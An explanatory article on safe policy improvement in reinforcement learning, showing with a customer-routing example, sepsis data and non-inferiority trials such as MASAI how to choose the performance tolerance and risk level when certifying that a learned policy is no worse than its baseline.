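# Certifying that a learned policy is no worse than its baseline: how to choose the risk level and the performance tolerance

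## What a certificate of improvement says

A certificate of improvement is a statistical guarantee about replacing an organisation's existing decision-making rule, which works tolerably well, with a new one proposed by a learning algorithm. An analyst uses a finite amount of data to certify that the new rule falls short of the old one by at most a stated margin, with a limit on the probability of certifying wrongly. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, usually call this safe policy improvement.

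Calling a new policy "safe" here means only that the analyst has strong statistical grounds for expecting it to do no worse than the policy already in use. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a disease that is sometimes terminal. Doctors already have a way of treating it, and the records of past patients might suggest a better one. Patients may still die under a new treatment policy that is safe in this sense. If the hospital's measure of a good treatment is flawed, a policy can also score higher on it while doing worse in ways the measure misses. Thomas raises this problem but treats it as a separate one.

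### Policies and their performance

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The rule may involve chance. For example, a treatment policy could give each patient with certain symptoms a 70% chance of receiving drug A and otherwise assign drug B.

The usual mathematical model of the world in which a policy acts is a Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, and the policy picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the step yields a number, the reward, which records how well things went. The word "Markov" refers to a simplifying assumption, that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action and not on how things got there. One complete run, with all its states, actions and rewards, is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount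 factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Two runs of the same policy will generally have different returns, because patients differ and outcomes are partly random. The performance of a policy π, written ρ(π), is therefore its expected return, the average over all the runs it might have. It depends on the transition probabilities of the real environment, which the analyst can only estimate from data.

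A policy often has access to only part of the state, as when a doctor can observe symptoms but not the infection causing them. Thomas uses a more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process, so that the guarantees still hold in this case. They no longer hold if the environment has changed since the data were collected, for example because a robot's joints have worn or bacteria have become resistant to a drug. Thomas warns that the analysis does not account for such changes.

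The baseline, π_b, is the policy now in use. The candidate, π, is the learned policy proposed to replace it.

A company uses a policy to route incoming customer requests. In this very simple Markov decision process, a request arrives, the policy picks a route, the reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the run ends. Performance is the long-run success rate. The company has trained a candidate policy and runs it and the current policy, the baseline, on the same 2,000 test requests, none of which played any part in the training. The candidate does better than the baseline on 270 requests, worse on 230 and the same on the remaining 1,500. Scoring these as +1, −1 and 0 gives a mean gain of (270 − 230)/2,000 = 0.02, or two percentage points. The standard deviation of the differences is √(500/2,000 − 0.02²), or about 0.5.

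### The formula

The certificate has this form:

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses the tolerance ζ and the risk level δ. The tolerance is the largest acceptable loss of performance relative to the baseline, so with ζ = 0 no loss is acceptable. If the routing company sets ζ = 0.01, it is correct to certify a candidate whose true success rate is half a percentage point below the baseline's, even though that candidate is a slightly worse router. The risk level δ is the largest probability of a wrong certificate that the user accepts, and 1 − δ is the confidence. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses δ = 0.05 in all its experiments. The user also defines the reward, and the meaning of ζ, δ and the certificate depends on that definition.

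The company's baseline and its candidate each have a fixed but unknown true success rate. Collecting more requests would change the company's estimates without changing either rate. For any particular candidate, the inequality inside the formula's brackets is therefore either true or false, with nothing random in it, so it seems unclear what the probability refers to.

Thomas reports meeting this confusion repeatedly when presenting the work, and answers it with a story. An executive asks a researcher for a 95% confidence lower bound on the performance of a new policy, and the researcher's method gives 0.8. The researcher should tell the executive that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, not that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95. The 95% describes the method, which gives a valid lower bound for at least 95% of the datasets it might have received. The 0.8 came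 from a single dataset, and nothing in the calculation shows whether the bound is valid for that one.

So on this account the randomness lies in the data, and the π in the formula has to stand for whatever policy comes out of the whole procedure. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made this explicit. They write the data as D, the algorithm as a, and its output as a(D), and require

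Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is any measure that is positive when the output is unacceptable. Putting g(π) = ρ(π_b) − ζ − ρ(π) gives back the certificate. A different week of requests would have produced different test results, and perhaps a different candidate too if the company had also trained on that week. If the candidate fails its test the baseline stays in place, and the baseline satisfies the inequality automatically.

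### Two readings of the probability

That was the frequentist reading. It holds the environment fixed and lets the dataset vary. Written out, with M for the environment and π_D for the policy that the procedure delivers from dataset D, it is

for every M: Pr( ρ(π_D, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ ), over datasets D drawn from M, is at least 1 − δ.

If a thousand companies had identical customers and baselines, used the same training and testing procedure, and each drew its own data, then at δ = 0.05 no more than about 50 of them should end up with a router that is worse than the tolerance allows. This limit has to hold for every environment M because the analyst does not know which one is real.

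The Bayesian reading turns this around. The dataset is the one the company actually has, and the environment is what varies. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments that expresses how plausible each one was before the data came in. Bayes's rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior distribution, and the certificate becomes

P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ, over environments M drawn from the posterior.

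*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) states the requirement this way. Suppose the routing company draws 10,000 environments from its posterior and the candidate is within tolerance in 9,600 of them. The company then has a Bayesian certificate at δ = 0.05, up to simulation error. On this reading, the researcher in Thomas's story may say something very close to the forbidden sentence, namely that, given these data and this prior, the probability that this particular candidate is good enough is at least 0.95. That statement is legitimate because of the prior, which someone has to supply.

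The literature uses the same letters and nearly the same formula for both kinds of bound, so a reader has to check each time what the probability ranges over. Laroche and colleagues, however, call the bounds from methods derived from the 2015 work frequentist and their own Bayesian.

### Two errors and a non-answer

A certification procedure can make two kinds of error. It can certify a candidate that is worse than the tolerance allows, which is a false acceptance, or fail to certify one that is good enough, which is a false rejection. A false acceptance is a Type 1 error, because the null hypothesis is that the candidate is bad, and certifying it requires enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

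The formula caps the probability of false acceptance at δ but places no limit on the probability of false rejection. The probability that a good enough candidate passes is called the power of the test, and an analyst who wants power has to secure it separately, mostly by collecting enough data. A false acceptance sends the routing company's customers through a worse router, which the company may notice. If the company instead falsely rejects an improvement, it keeps the router it had and will probably never learn what it missed.

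When a procedure cannot certify any candidate, it returns "no solution found" and the baseline stays. That result should not count as evidence that the candidate is bad. Thomas and colleagues (2015) tested three versions of their algorithm on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. The most cautious version never changed the policy with 50 trajectories of data, but it could with 900. With 5,000, all three versions switched to an optimal policy. Better policies therefore existed even when the cautious version could not certify one from 50 trajectories.

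Returning "no solution found" is harmless only when there is something to fall back on, such as the routing company's old router. Thomas and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that their formulation may not be viable for applications that require some other decision. They also point out that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" meets every constraint of this type. Such an algorithm is useless, even though it never makes a false acceptance.

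### Why a safe algorithm is not the same as a safe policy

That useless algorithm illustrates an easily missed distinction that Thomas and colleagues drew in 2015 between a safe algorithm and a safe policy. They call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the required performance is at most δ. This is a property of the procedure and holds before any data arrive. They call an individual policy safe if the data justify confidence, at level 1 − δ, that it performs as required. Whether it actually does is a separate fact about the policy, which no dataset changes.

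With confidence 1 − δ, a safe algorithm will return either a good policy or none. This does not mean that, when an algorithm safe at δ = 0.05 returns a policy, the user can be 95% confident in that policy. Thomas's dissertation gives a counter-example. Suppose an algorithm ignores the data, returns "no solution found" with probability 0.95, and returns some policy the rest of the time. It is safe at δ = 0.05 because it returns a policy in only 5% of cases. If the user demands a level of performance that no policy can reach, every policy the algorithm returns is bad, but the algorithm is still safe.

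The counter-example is contrived, but the same effect occurs in ordinary practice. Suppose the routing company tests 200 candidates over several years, each on its own fresh data with δ = 0.05, and only 20 of them are good enough. Of the 180 bad ones, up to 9 may pass on average. If the tests have a power of one half, 10 of the good ones pass. The company then holds 19 certificates, of which 9 are wrong, even though each test had at most a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate. How far to trust a certificate therefore depends on how many of the candidates were good enough, which δ alone doesn't show.

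In the dissertation, Thomas renamed the method from "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement" for a related reason. The old name suggested that the method would improve the policy with high confidence, when it may leave the policy unchanged.

### Where the idea comes from

The Bayesian form comes from Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. They observed that a strategy computed from an estimated model often performs quite differently from what its designer expected, and proposed judging strategies by percentiles of their performance under uncertainty about the model. Laroche and colleagues credit them with the criterion. The 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues introduced frequentist certificates computed from logged data. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) was a forerunner,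 but Thomas and colleagues found that on a small gridworld it needed more trajectories to make a single change than their plots could show. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) objected to the practice of comparing a pessimistic estimate of the candidate with an optimistic estimate of the baseline, because under enough uncertainty the baseline itself can fail that test. They instead compared the two policies within each possible environment and looked for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage. In 2019, Laroche and colleagues introduced SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever the data are too thin to justify departing from it. The same year, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the guarantee from drops in performance to any undesirable behaviour that a user can define, such as an increase in low blood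 sugar under a new insulin-dosing policy. They called algorithms with such guarantees Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

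## Choosing what to compare and how much loss to tolerate

Before looking at any data, the user has to decide which outcome counts as performance, what to compare the candidate with, and how large a loss ζ is acceptable. These choices cannot be derived statistically, and a certificate means little if they are poor.

### The outcome

A policy can raise the average outcome while harming some people. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A decision-maker who maximises the average would treat the whole group. The routing company's test shows a milder version of this problem. Its candidate gained 40 successes overall but failed 230 requests that the baseline had handled correctly, or 11.5% of the total. A certificate on the mean return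 reflects only the net gain, so it doesn't show how many of these failures occurred.

How much that matters depends on who bears the losses. If each customer sends hundreds of requests and the new failures fall at random, gains and losses roughly cancel for each customer, and the mean success rate is a sensible outcome to compare. The mean is a poor choice if most of the 230 failures fall on customers who write in one language, or if each person gets a single attempt, as a patient often does.

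One remedy is to measure several outcomes and require the candidate to hold up on each. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the SPIBB method in this way. In this report's notation their requirement is

P( for every k: ρ_k(π) ≥ ρ_k(π_b) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ρ_k is the expected return on objective k. The user can still weight the objectives to tell the algorithm what to maximise, but the weights play no part in the guarantee. A certificate on the weighted sum would be much weaker. It would require only that

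λ₀ × (gain on objective 0) + λ₁ × (gain on objective 1) ≥ −ζ

and a large enough gain on objective 0 can offset any loss on objective 1.

Satija and colleagues tried the method on the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, scored at the end of a patient's stay as +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. The other penalised treatments that doctors had rarely given to patients in the same condition. A policy trained on survival alone had an estimated survival return of 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the clinicians, but its penalty for rare treatments was 27.6, about twice the clinicians' 13.6. When the method protected both objectives, the learned policy stayed close to the clinicians, with a survival return of 66.1 and a penalty of 13.4.

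The estimate of 97.7 is hard to trust because it would mean that almost nobody died, and it comes from records in which doctors seldom did what the policy recommends. Satija and colleagues warn that such estimates are only a proxy for real performance. Protecting the second objective therefore also guarded against an overestimate of the first.

In a variant built on the frequentist methods of Thomas and colleagues, Satija and colleagues test each of d objectives at risk level δ/d. This is more cautious than necessary for a single candidate fixed before the test data arrive. If the candidate must pass every test, testing each objective at the full δ is enough, because a candidate that is unacceptable on some objective passes that objective's test with probability at most δ. The larger problem with adding objectives is that a good candidate becomes less likely to pass. One that has a 90% chance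 of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

Even a long list of objectives consists of averages. Jin and Egami instead limit the chance that the policy harms an individual. For outcomes that are either good or bad, they require

Pr( the outcome under the policy is worse than it would have been under the status quo ) ≤ α

where the probability covers both the data and the next person to arrive. If the policy then handles m new people, it harms at most mα of them on average.

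Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly in a patient, because each patient receives either the new treatment or the old one. The routing company can observe it by running both routers on the same request, as long as a repeated run would give the same result. Suppose the baseline succeeded on 1,600 of the 2,000 test requests (80%) and the candidate on 1,640 (82%). If the company had known only these two rates, from separate batches of requests, the share of requests harmed could have been anything from 0 to 18%. The upper limit is the candidate's failure rate, because the candidate fails every harmed request.

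Jin and Egami work with this worst case. They take data from a randomised experiment and mark everyone the treatment might have harmed, meaning people who were treated and did badly or went untreated and did well. A model scores how safe the treatment looks for each person. For each new person, the method computes roughly what share of a calibration group is both marked and scored at least as safe as that person. It recommends treatment only if that share is at most α. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the method will then withhold treatment from many people who would have benefited.

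They applied this to an experiment that used conversations with ChatGPT to try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. An outcome counted as good if the participant's belief score ended below 50 out of 100. Treating all 667 people in the test group would have harmed an estimated 3.9%, above the chosen limit of 2.5%. The method selected 605 of them for treatment, with an estimated harm rate of 2.5%, and the estimated share of good outcomes fell from 27.4% to 25.4%. The two harm estimates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off but does not measure it precisely.

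The limit applies to everyone who arrives, treated or not, so a policy that treats only 5% of people can satisfy α = 0.025 while harming half of those it treats. Every harm also counts equally toward the limit, regardless of severity. The routing candidate, which harmed 11.5% of requests, would exceed any limit a cautious user might set, but the company may reasonably prefer it because a customer whose request fails can usually try again. The company therefore keeps the mean success rate as its outcome.

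### The comparator

The candidate's estimated success rate is 82%, but the company still has to decide what to compare it with. If a contract requires the company to succeed on 78% of requests, then 78% is a known threshold, and only the candidate's rate has estimation error. However, beating the threshold does not show that the candidate is as good as the baseline.

The baseline's 80% is estimated from a finite sample. The table gives the lower bound on the candidate's gain at δ = 0.05 for four ways of treating that estimate, using a normal approximation. The second row assumes the company found the same two rates on separate batches of 2,000 requests.

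| How the company treats the baseline | Standard error of the gain (points) | Lower bound on the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% taken as exact | 0.86 | +0.59 |
| Estimated from a separate batch of requests | 1.24 | −0.04 |
| Paired with the candidate, request by request | 1.12 | +0.16 |
| Separate bounds on each router, at 2.5% each | – | −1.44 |

The top row has the best bound only because it leaves out the baseline's half of the uncertainty. Suppose the company measured its baseline on 2,000 requests last year, tests a candidate on 2,000 new ones with ζ = 0, and treats last year's figure as exact. A candidate very slightly worse than the baseline would then pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%, because the difference between two estimates has twice the variance that the company allowed for. If last year's figure came from only 500 requests, the false acceptance rate would be about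 23%. With 20,000 requests it would be just under 6%, which many users could accept.

In the frequentist variant of their method, Satija and colleagues compare the candidate's lower bound with the baseline's average return in the data. They prove a limit on the chance of accepting a candidate that is worse than this observed average. If the baseline's returns happened to be low during data collection, a candidate can beat the average and still have a lower expected return than the baseline.

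The bottom row of the table errs in the opposite direction because it uses the lopsided comparison that Petrik and colleagues objected to. The calculation is valid, but it assumes that both estimates are far off in the directions least favorable to the learned policy. Under that assumption, the company would not get its certificate even at ζ = 0.01.

Pairing avoids both faults and is worth arranging whenever the environment allows it. The company computes the difference on each request and puts one bound on the mean of those differences, which includes the uncertainty about the baseline. A batch of unusually hard requests lowers both routers' scores, so its effect largely cancels out. The benefit is modest here because the two routers disagree on a quarter of requests. If they had disagreed on only 100 requests, with the candidate doing better on 70 and the baseline on 30, the mean gain would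 still be two points but the standard error would fall to 0.5 points.

A different kind of error arises when nobody has a record of what the baseline policy is, as with doctors whose habits appear only in patients' charts. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, reconstruct the baseline from how often it took each action in each state, and prove that the certificate survives with larger numbers in it. The risk level rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ is a further risk that the user chooses, and the tolerance rises from ζ to

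ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2N )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of trajectories. For a one-step routing problem with 10 types of request, 4 routes, 2,000 requests and δ′ = 0.01, the added tolerance is 0.37, which is 37 times a ζ of 0.01. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2.8 million requests. In experiments by Simão and colleagues, using the reconstructed baseline reduced performance only slightly, so the formula is far more pessimistic than the typical case. A user who needs the guarantee itself should record the baseline's action probabilities.

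### Accepting a loss, or requiring a gain

Medical statisticians call a test with ζ above zero a non-inferiority test. Setting ζ = 0 is strict because a candidate exactly as good as the baseline then passes in only a fraction δ of datasets, no matter how many requests the company collects.

Sometimes equality is not enough. Replacing a router may mean retraining staff and discovering a new set of faults, so the company might insist on a required gain τ:

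Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) + τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the same certificate with ζ = −τ. Tests of whether a candidate is better, by τ or by any amount, are called superiority tests.

The company has set ζ = 0.01. The baseline fails 200 requests in every 1,000, so the company will accept a candidate that fails up to 210. The paired data give a lower bound on the gain of +0.16 points, well above −1, so the candidate passes. The same bound supports a certificate at ζ = 0, but not one at τ = 0.01. Comparing one bound with several thresholds adds no risk of error, because all the resulting statements are true whenever the bound holds.

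### Reasons for a number

The most direct way to justify a particular ζ is to find the smallest loss that would matter to the people affected. For a company that handles 50,000 requests a week, ten more failures per 1,000 requests means 500 more failures a week. The company can estimate how much these would cost and how many customers would leave because of them. If those consequences are intolerable, ζ is too large, even though a smaller ζ requires more data.

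Another approach is to keep a set fraction of the baseline's reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) does this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The learner may experiment, but with high probability its total expected reward must never fall below a chosen fraction of what the baseline would have earned by the same point. To match ζ = 0.01, the routing company would keep 98.75% of the baseline's successes, since 0.9875 × 0.80 = 0.79. The more requests the baseline handles, the more the company can experiment. After 1,000 requests handled by the baseline, it could send 12 more requests to an untested router and still meet the requirement even if all 12 failed.

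Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the baseline's reward makes sense only when zero reward is a meaningful reference point. If the baseline's return is −100, then 90% of it is −90, and a rule intended to permit a small loss requires an improvement. The baseline's total reward can also differ from the benefit it provides. If the baseline succeeds on 80% of requests and sending them to routes at random would succeed on 60%, the baseline contributes 20 points, and a ζ of one point allows a loss of a twentieth of that contribution.

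### How drug regulators set the margin

Drug regulators have thought hardest about that last comparison. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a company tests its new drug against the standard one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to choose the margin M, the medical counterpart of ζ. The largest permissible value, M1, is the whole effect of the standard drug over placebo, estimated from past trials. A new drug that falls short of the standard one by less than M1 still has some effect. Trials usually use a smaller margin, M2, to preserve a clinically important part of the standard drug's benefit. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its shortfall is below the margin.

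Suppose an analyst uses the fixed-margin method, and past trials found that the standard drug cures 12 more patients per 100 than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 16. The analyst sets M1 to 8, the cautious end of the interval. Doctors judge that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 is 4. In the new trial, the new drug cures 1 fewer patient per 100 than the standard drug, with an interval from 1.5 more to 3.5 fewer. Since 3.5 is less than 4, the new drug is non-inferior. If the interval had extended to 5 fewer, the trial would have shown that the new drug works but not that it keeps enough of the benefit.

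The alternative is the synthesis method. EFSPI, a federation of European pharmaceutical statisticians, noted in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft that this method differs from the fixed-margin method only in how it combines the uncertainty of the old trials with that of the new one. In the example, the uncertainty is 2 for the halved historical effect and 2.5 for the new trial. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them, giving 4.5. The synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, giving 3.2, so the drug passes more easily. The routing company faced the same choice between bounding its two routers separately and bounding the difference between them.

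Regulators use M1 to check whether a new drug is better than nothing. That standard is too low for someone replacing a policy that works. Under M1, the routing company could accept a loss of nearly 20 points as long as its new router still beat chance. The FDA warns that a non-inferior drug need not be as effective as the standard one, or even nearly so. A trial can even show that a drug is both non-inferior and demonstrably worse, as it would have in the example if the interval for the shortfall had run from 0.5 to 3.5.

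The method also relies on the standard drug having worked as usual during the new trial. If it did nothing, for instance because the patients had a resistant infection, then matching it doesn't show that the new drug works. A company faces the same problem if it sets ζ as a share of its baseline's benefit. If requests have changed so much that the old router now does no better than chance, a candidate can match it and still be useless.

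### The MASAI trial

A user can also accept a loss in exchange for something else, such as lower cost or faster service. The MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening is an example. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

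The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The number of cancers detected would have been a quicker but more doubtful measure. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, had earlier reported on the first 80,000 women. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, but more than half of the difference was in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some cases never would.

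The investigators set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. Among about 106,000 women, the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI-supported procedure was non-inferior. The trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

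The best estimate favours the AI group, but the data are also compatible with 18% more interval cancers, so they would have failed a 15% margin. The absolute risk is small. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

Lång and colleagues say they set the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. They do not quantify the trade-off, but their figures allow a rough estimate. AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3%, or about 920 per 1,000 women. The margin therefore allowed up to one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or about 52 hours of work at their assumed rate of 50 readings an hour. A health service short of radiologists might accept that, while a woman who has the extra cancer might not. Stating the margin in these terms at least lets both sides argue about the same trade-off.

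The trial also had a known threshold. The investigators could have stopped it if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1. But the existing programme was finding about 5 per 1,000, so a procedure that lost more than a third of those detections could still have stayed above the threshold. The threshold served as a safety limit for stopping the trial, and the comparison with the control group served to certify the AI procedure.

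### Real units, fixed in advance

It is hard to tell from a percentage how much harm a tolerance permits. The routing company's ζ can be described as a 1.25% loss of successes or a 5% rise in failures, and a reader would react differently to each. Both mean 10 more failures per 1,000 requests, so the company should state it that way. Margins from different trials are also hard to compare until someone converts them to counts. The British trial *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance* had an absolute margin of 3% in survival from breast cancer. That allows nearly 30 more deaths per 1,000 women, all of whom had already had breast cancer, even though 3% sounds far stricter than MASAI's 20%. A relative margin also depends on the baseline. If MASAI's control group had had twice as many interval cancers, the same 20% would have permitted twice as many extra ones.

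The conversion matters even more when the tolerance comes from an algorithm. Satija and colleagues prove that their learned policy loses at most εv_max/(1 − γ) on each objective, where ε is a setting that limits departures from the baseline and v_max is the largest possible value. For the survival objective in the sepsis study, v_max is 100 and γ is 0.99. At ε = 0.01, the smallest setting in their simulations, the permitted loss is 100 points on a scale from −100 to 100. If we ignore discounting, that would let survival fall from about 82% to 32%. The policies did much better than this in simulation, but no hospital would accept the loss the proof permits. Objectives in different units also need separate tolerances, because a single ζ cannot suit both deaths and rare treatments.

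The user has to fix ζ before seeing the data. A lower bound is valid whatever the tolerance, so a company that finds a bound of −1.8 points can report with 95% confidence that it would lose no more than 1.8 points. But it cannot then decide that 2 points was acceptable all along. If the company is willing to raise ζ from 0.01 to 0.02 whenever a candidate narrowly fails, its real tolerance is 0.02. A router just over one point worse than the baseline would have passed at most 5% of the time under the original rule, but now passes about 23% of the time. The company should therefore record its tolerance of 10 extra failures per 1,000 requests, and its reasons, before the test begins. It should also record whether the allowance applies once or to every future replacement, since small losses can add up.

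## Choosing the risk level

The routing company has set its tolerance at 10 extra failures per 1,000 requests. It must now choose δ, the largest chance it will accept of certifying a router that exceeds that tolerance. At δ = 0.05, a router just over the tolerance would pass about 5% of the time, and worse routers would pass less often. One with 30 more failures per 1,000 requests than the baseline would pass about 0.03% of the time.

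The risk level means little without the tolerance. The paired test has a standard error of 1.12 points, so with a risk level of δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of ζ = 0.01 (one point), the company certifies any candidate whose measured gain is above 1.645 × 1.12 − 1 = 0.84 points. A router exactly as good as the baseline would pass about 23% of the time. The company therefore has a 5% risk of certifying a router that is one point worse than the baseline, and a risk of up to about 23% of certifying one that is worse by less than a point.

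### How many certificates are wrong

A δ of 0.05 is not the chance that the policy just certified is bad. In the example of 200 candidates, of which 180 were bad, 9 of the 19 certificates were wrong. Suppose instead that 80% of the company's candidates are unacceptable, with the power still at 0.5. Then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of all candidates are bad and pass, while 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 are good and pass. Of the 0.14 that pass, 0.04 / 0.14 = 29% are unacceptable. In general, if q is the share of candidates that are bad,

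share of certificates that are wrong = qδ / (qδ + (1 − q) × power)

This is a worst case, because it assumes that every bad candidate sits just beyond the tolerance, where it is hardest to catch.

Lowering δ reduces the share but also the power. The table keeps q at 80% and assumes that the good candidates beat the baseline by 0.84 points. With 2,000 requests, that advantage gives a power of one half at δ = 0.05.

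| δ | Power, 2,000 requests | Certificates wrong | Power, 8,000 requests | Certificates wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 79% | 50% | 99% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 29% | 95% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 14% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 7% | 5% | 58% | 0.7% |

With 2,000 requests, the company must reject 93% of its good candidates to bring the share of wrong certificates down to 5%. With 8,000 requests, it can reach 5% and still accept most of its good candidates.

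The company never observes q directly, but it can estimate q from the share of past candidates that passed. If 14% passed at δ = 0.05 and the power was about 0.5, then q was about (0.5 − 0.14) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 80%. The estimate is rough because the power depends on how good the good candidates were.

### Working from costs

Suppose deploying a bad policy costs L, deploying a good one gains G, and keeping the baseline costs nothing. If the candidate is bad with probability p, deploying it is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)G ≥ pL, that is, when

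p ≤ G / (G + L)

If a bad deployment loses 19 times what a good one gains, the limit on p is 1/20, or 0.05. Here p is the posterior probability that this candidate is bad given the data, so computing it requires a prior. This limit does not justify setting δ = 0.05, because δ is the probability that a bad candidate passes.

Converting one into the other takes the base rate and the power. The formula for the share of wrong certificates stays within the limit when

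δ ≤ power × ((1 − q) / q) × (G / L)

At a ratio of 19 to 1, the table shows that the company would need a δ of about 0.001 with 2,000 requests, or 0.01 with 8,000, just to about break even on its certificates. To earn the most, it would need to apply the 5% limit to each candidate separately, using that candidate's own data, because a candidate that barely passes is riskier than the average one that passes. With 2,000 requests, that means a δ of about 0.0003.

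δ can also be derived from the penalties for errors without a prior. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) describes a textbook version with a penalty of K points for each false acceptance and 1 point for each false rejection. A router just on the bad side of the line has an expected loss of Kδ. One just on the good side also passes with a probability of about δ, so its expected loss is about 1 − δ. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, which gives δ = 1/(K + 1), and K = 19 again gives 0.05. Tetenov does not find this a convincing defence of the usual levels, because the penalty is the same for approving a treatment that is barely worse and one that is far worse, and because a ratio of 19 seems large for many problems.

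For the routing company, the ratio of L to G is much smaller. A router just beyond the tolerance loses 10 requests per 1,000, and a typical good one gains 8.4. If both would stay in service equally long, L is about 1.2 times G and the limit on p is 46%. At δ = 0.05, 29% of certificates are wrong, so the company gains on average and can keep that level. It would lose on average if a bad deployment lost more than 2.5 times what a good one gained, which might happen if customers left permanently.

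### When the developer stands to gain

These calculations treat the share of bad candidates as fixed. It may instead depend on δ, because people who profit from approval will submit more bad candidates if bad candidates pass more easily. Tetenov builds a theory of testing on this. A regulator announces an approval rule. A developer, who knows how good the product is, then decides whether to pay c for a trial. Approval would bring the developer a benefit b. A developer with a bad product has at most a probability δ of approval, so the trial loses money on average if

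δ × b < c, or δ < c / b

At that level, developers who know that their products are bad do not apply, so the regulator doesn't need to know how common bad products are. Without this deterrence, a regulator who wanted the best worst-case outcome would have to reject everything, because any rule that approves some products will sometimes approve a harmful one. Tetenov also considers a regulator with a prior, who sets a looser standard and lets some slightly bad products through so that more good ones pass. But this standard approaches c/b as the assumed share of bad proposals approaches one.

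The level therefore depends on the cost of the trial and the profit from approval. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates it for the large final trials that precede drug approval. These trials cost $119.2 million on average. Tetenov uses the average research spending per approved drug, $802 million, as a stand-in for profit and gets a level of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times the average, which lowers the level to 2.7%. Both estimates rely on averages because Tetenov had no cost and profit figures for individual drugs.

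*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a regulator that ignores the developer's profit can end up approving mostly ineffective drugs. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80%. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.5% makes it unprofitable again to apply with an ineffective drug.

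Bates and colleagues also apply the calculation to simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming trial costs of $50 million. If approval requires two successful trials, each with a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug, such a drug has a 0.0625% chance of approval. A company submitting a placebo that would earn $10 billion if approved would then lose $44 million on average. If one success in two trials were enough, it would gain $444 million on average. Bates and colleagues therefore worry about proposals to relax the standard of evidence, including an analysis that recommends levels from 1% to 30% depending on the disease but leaves out how companies would respond.

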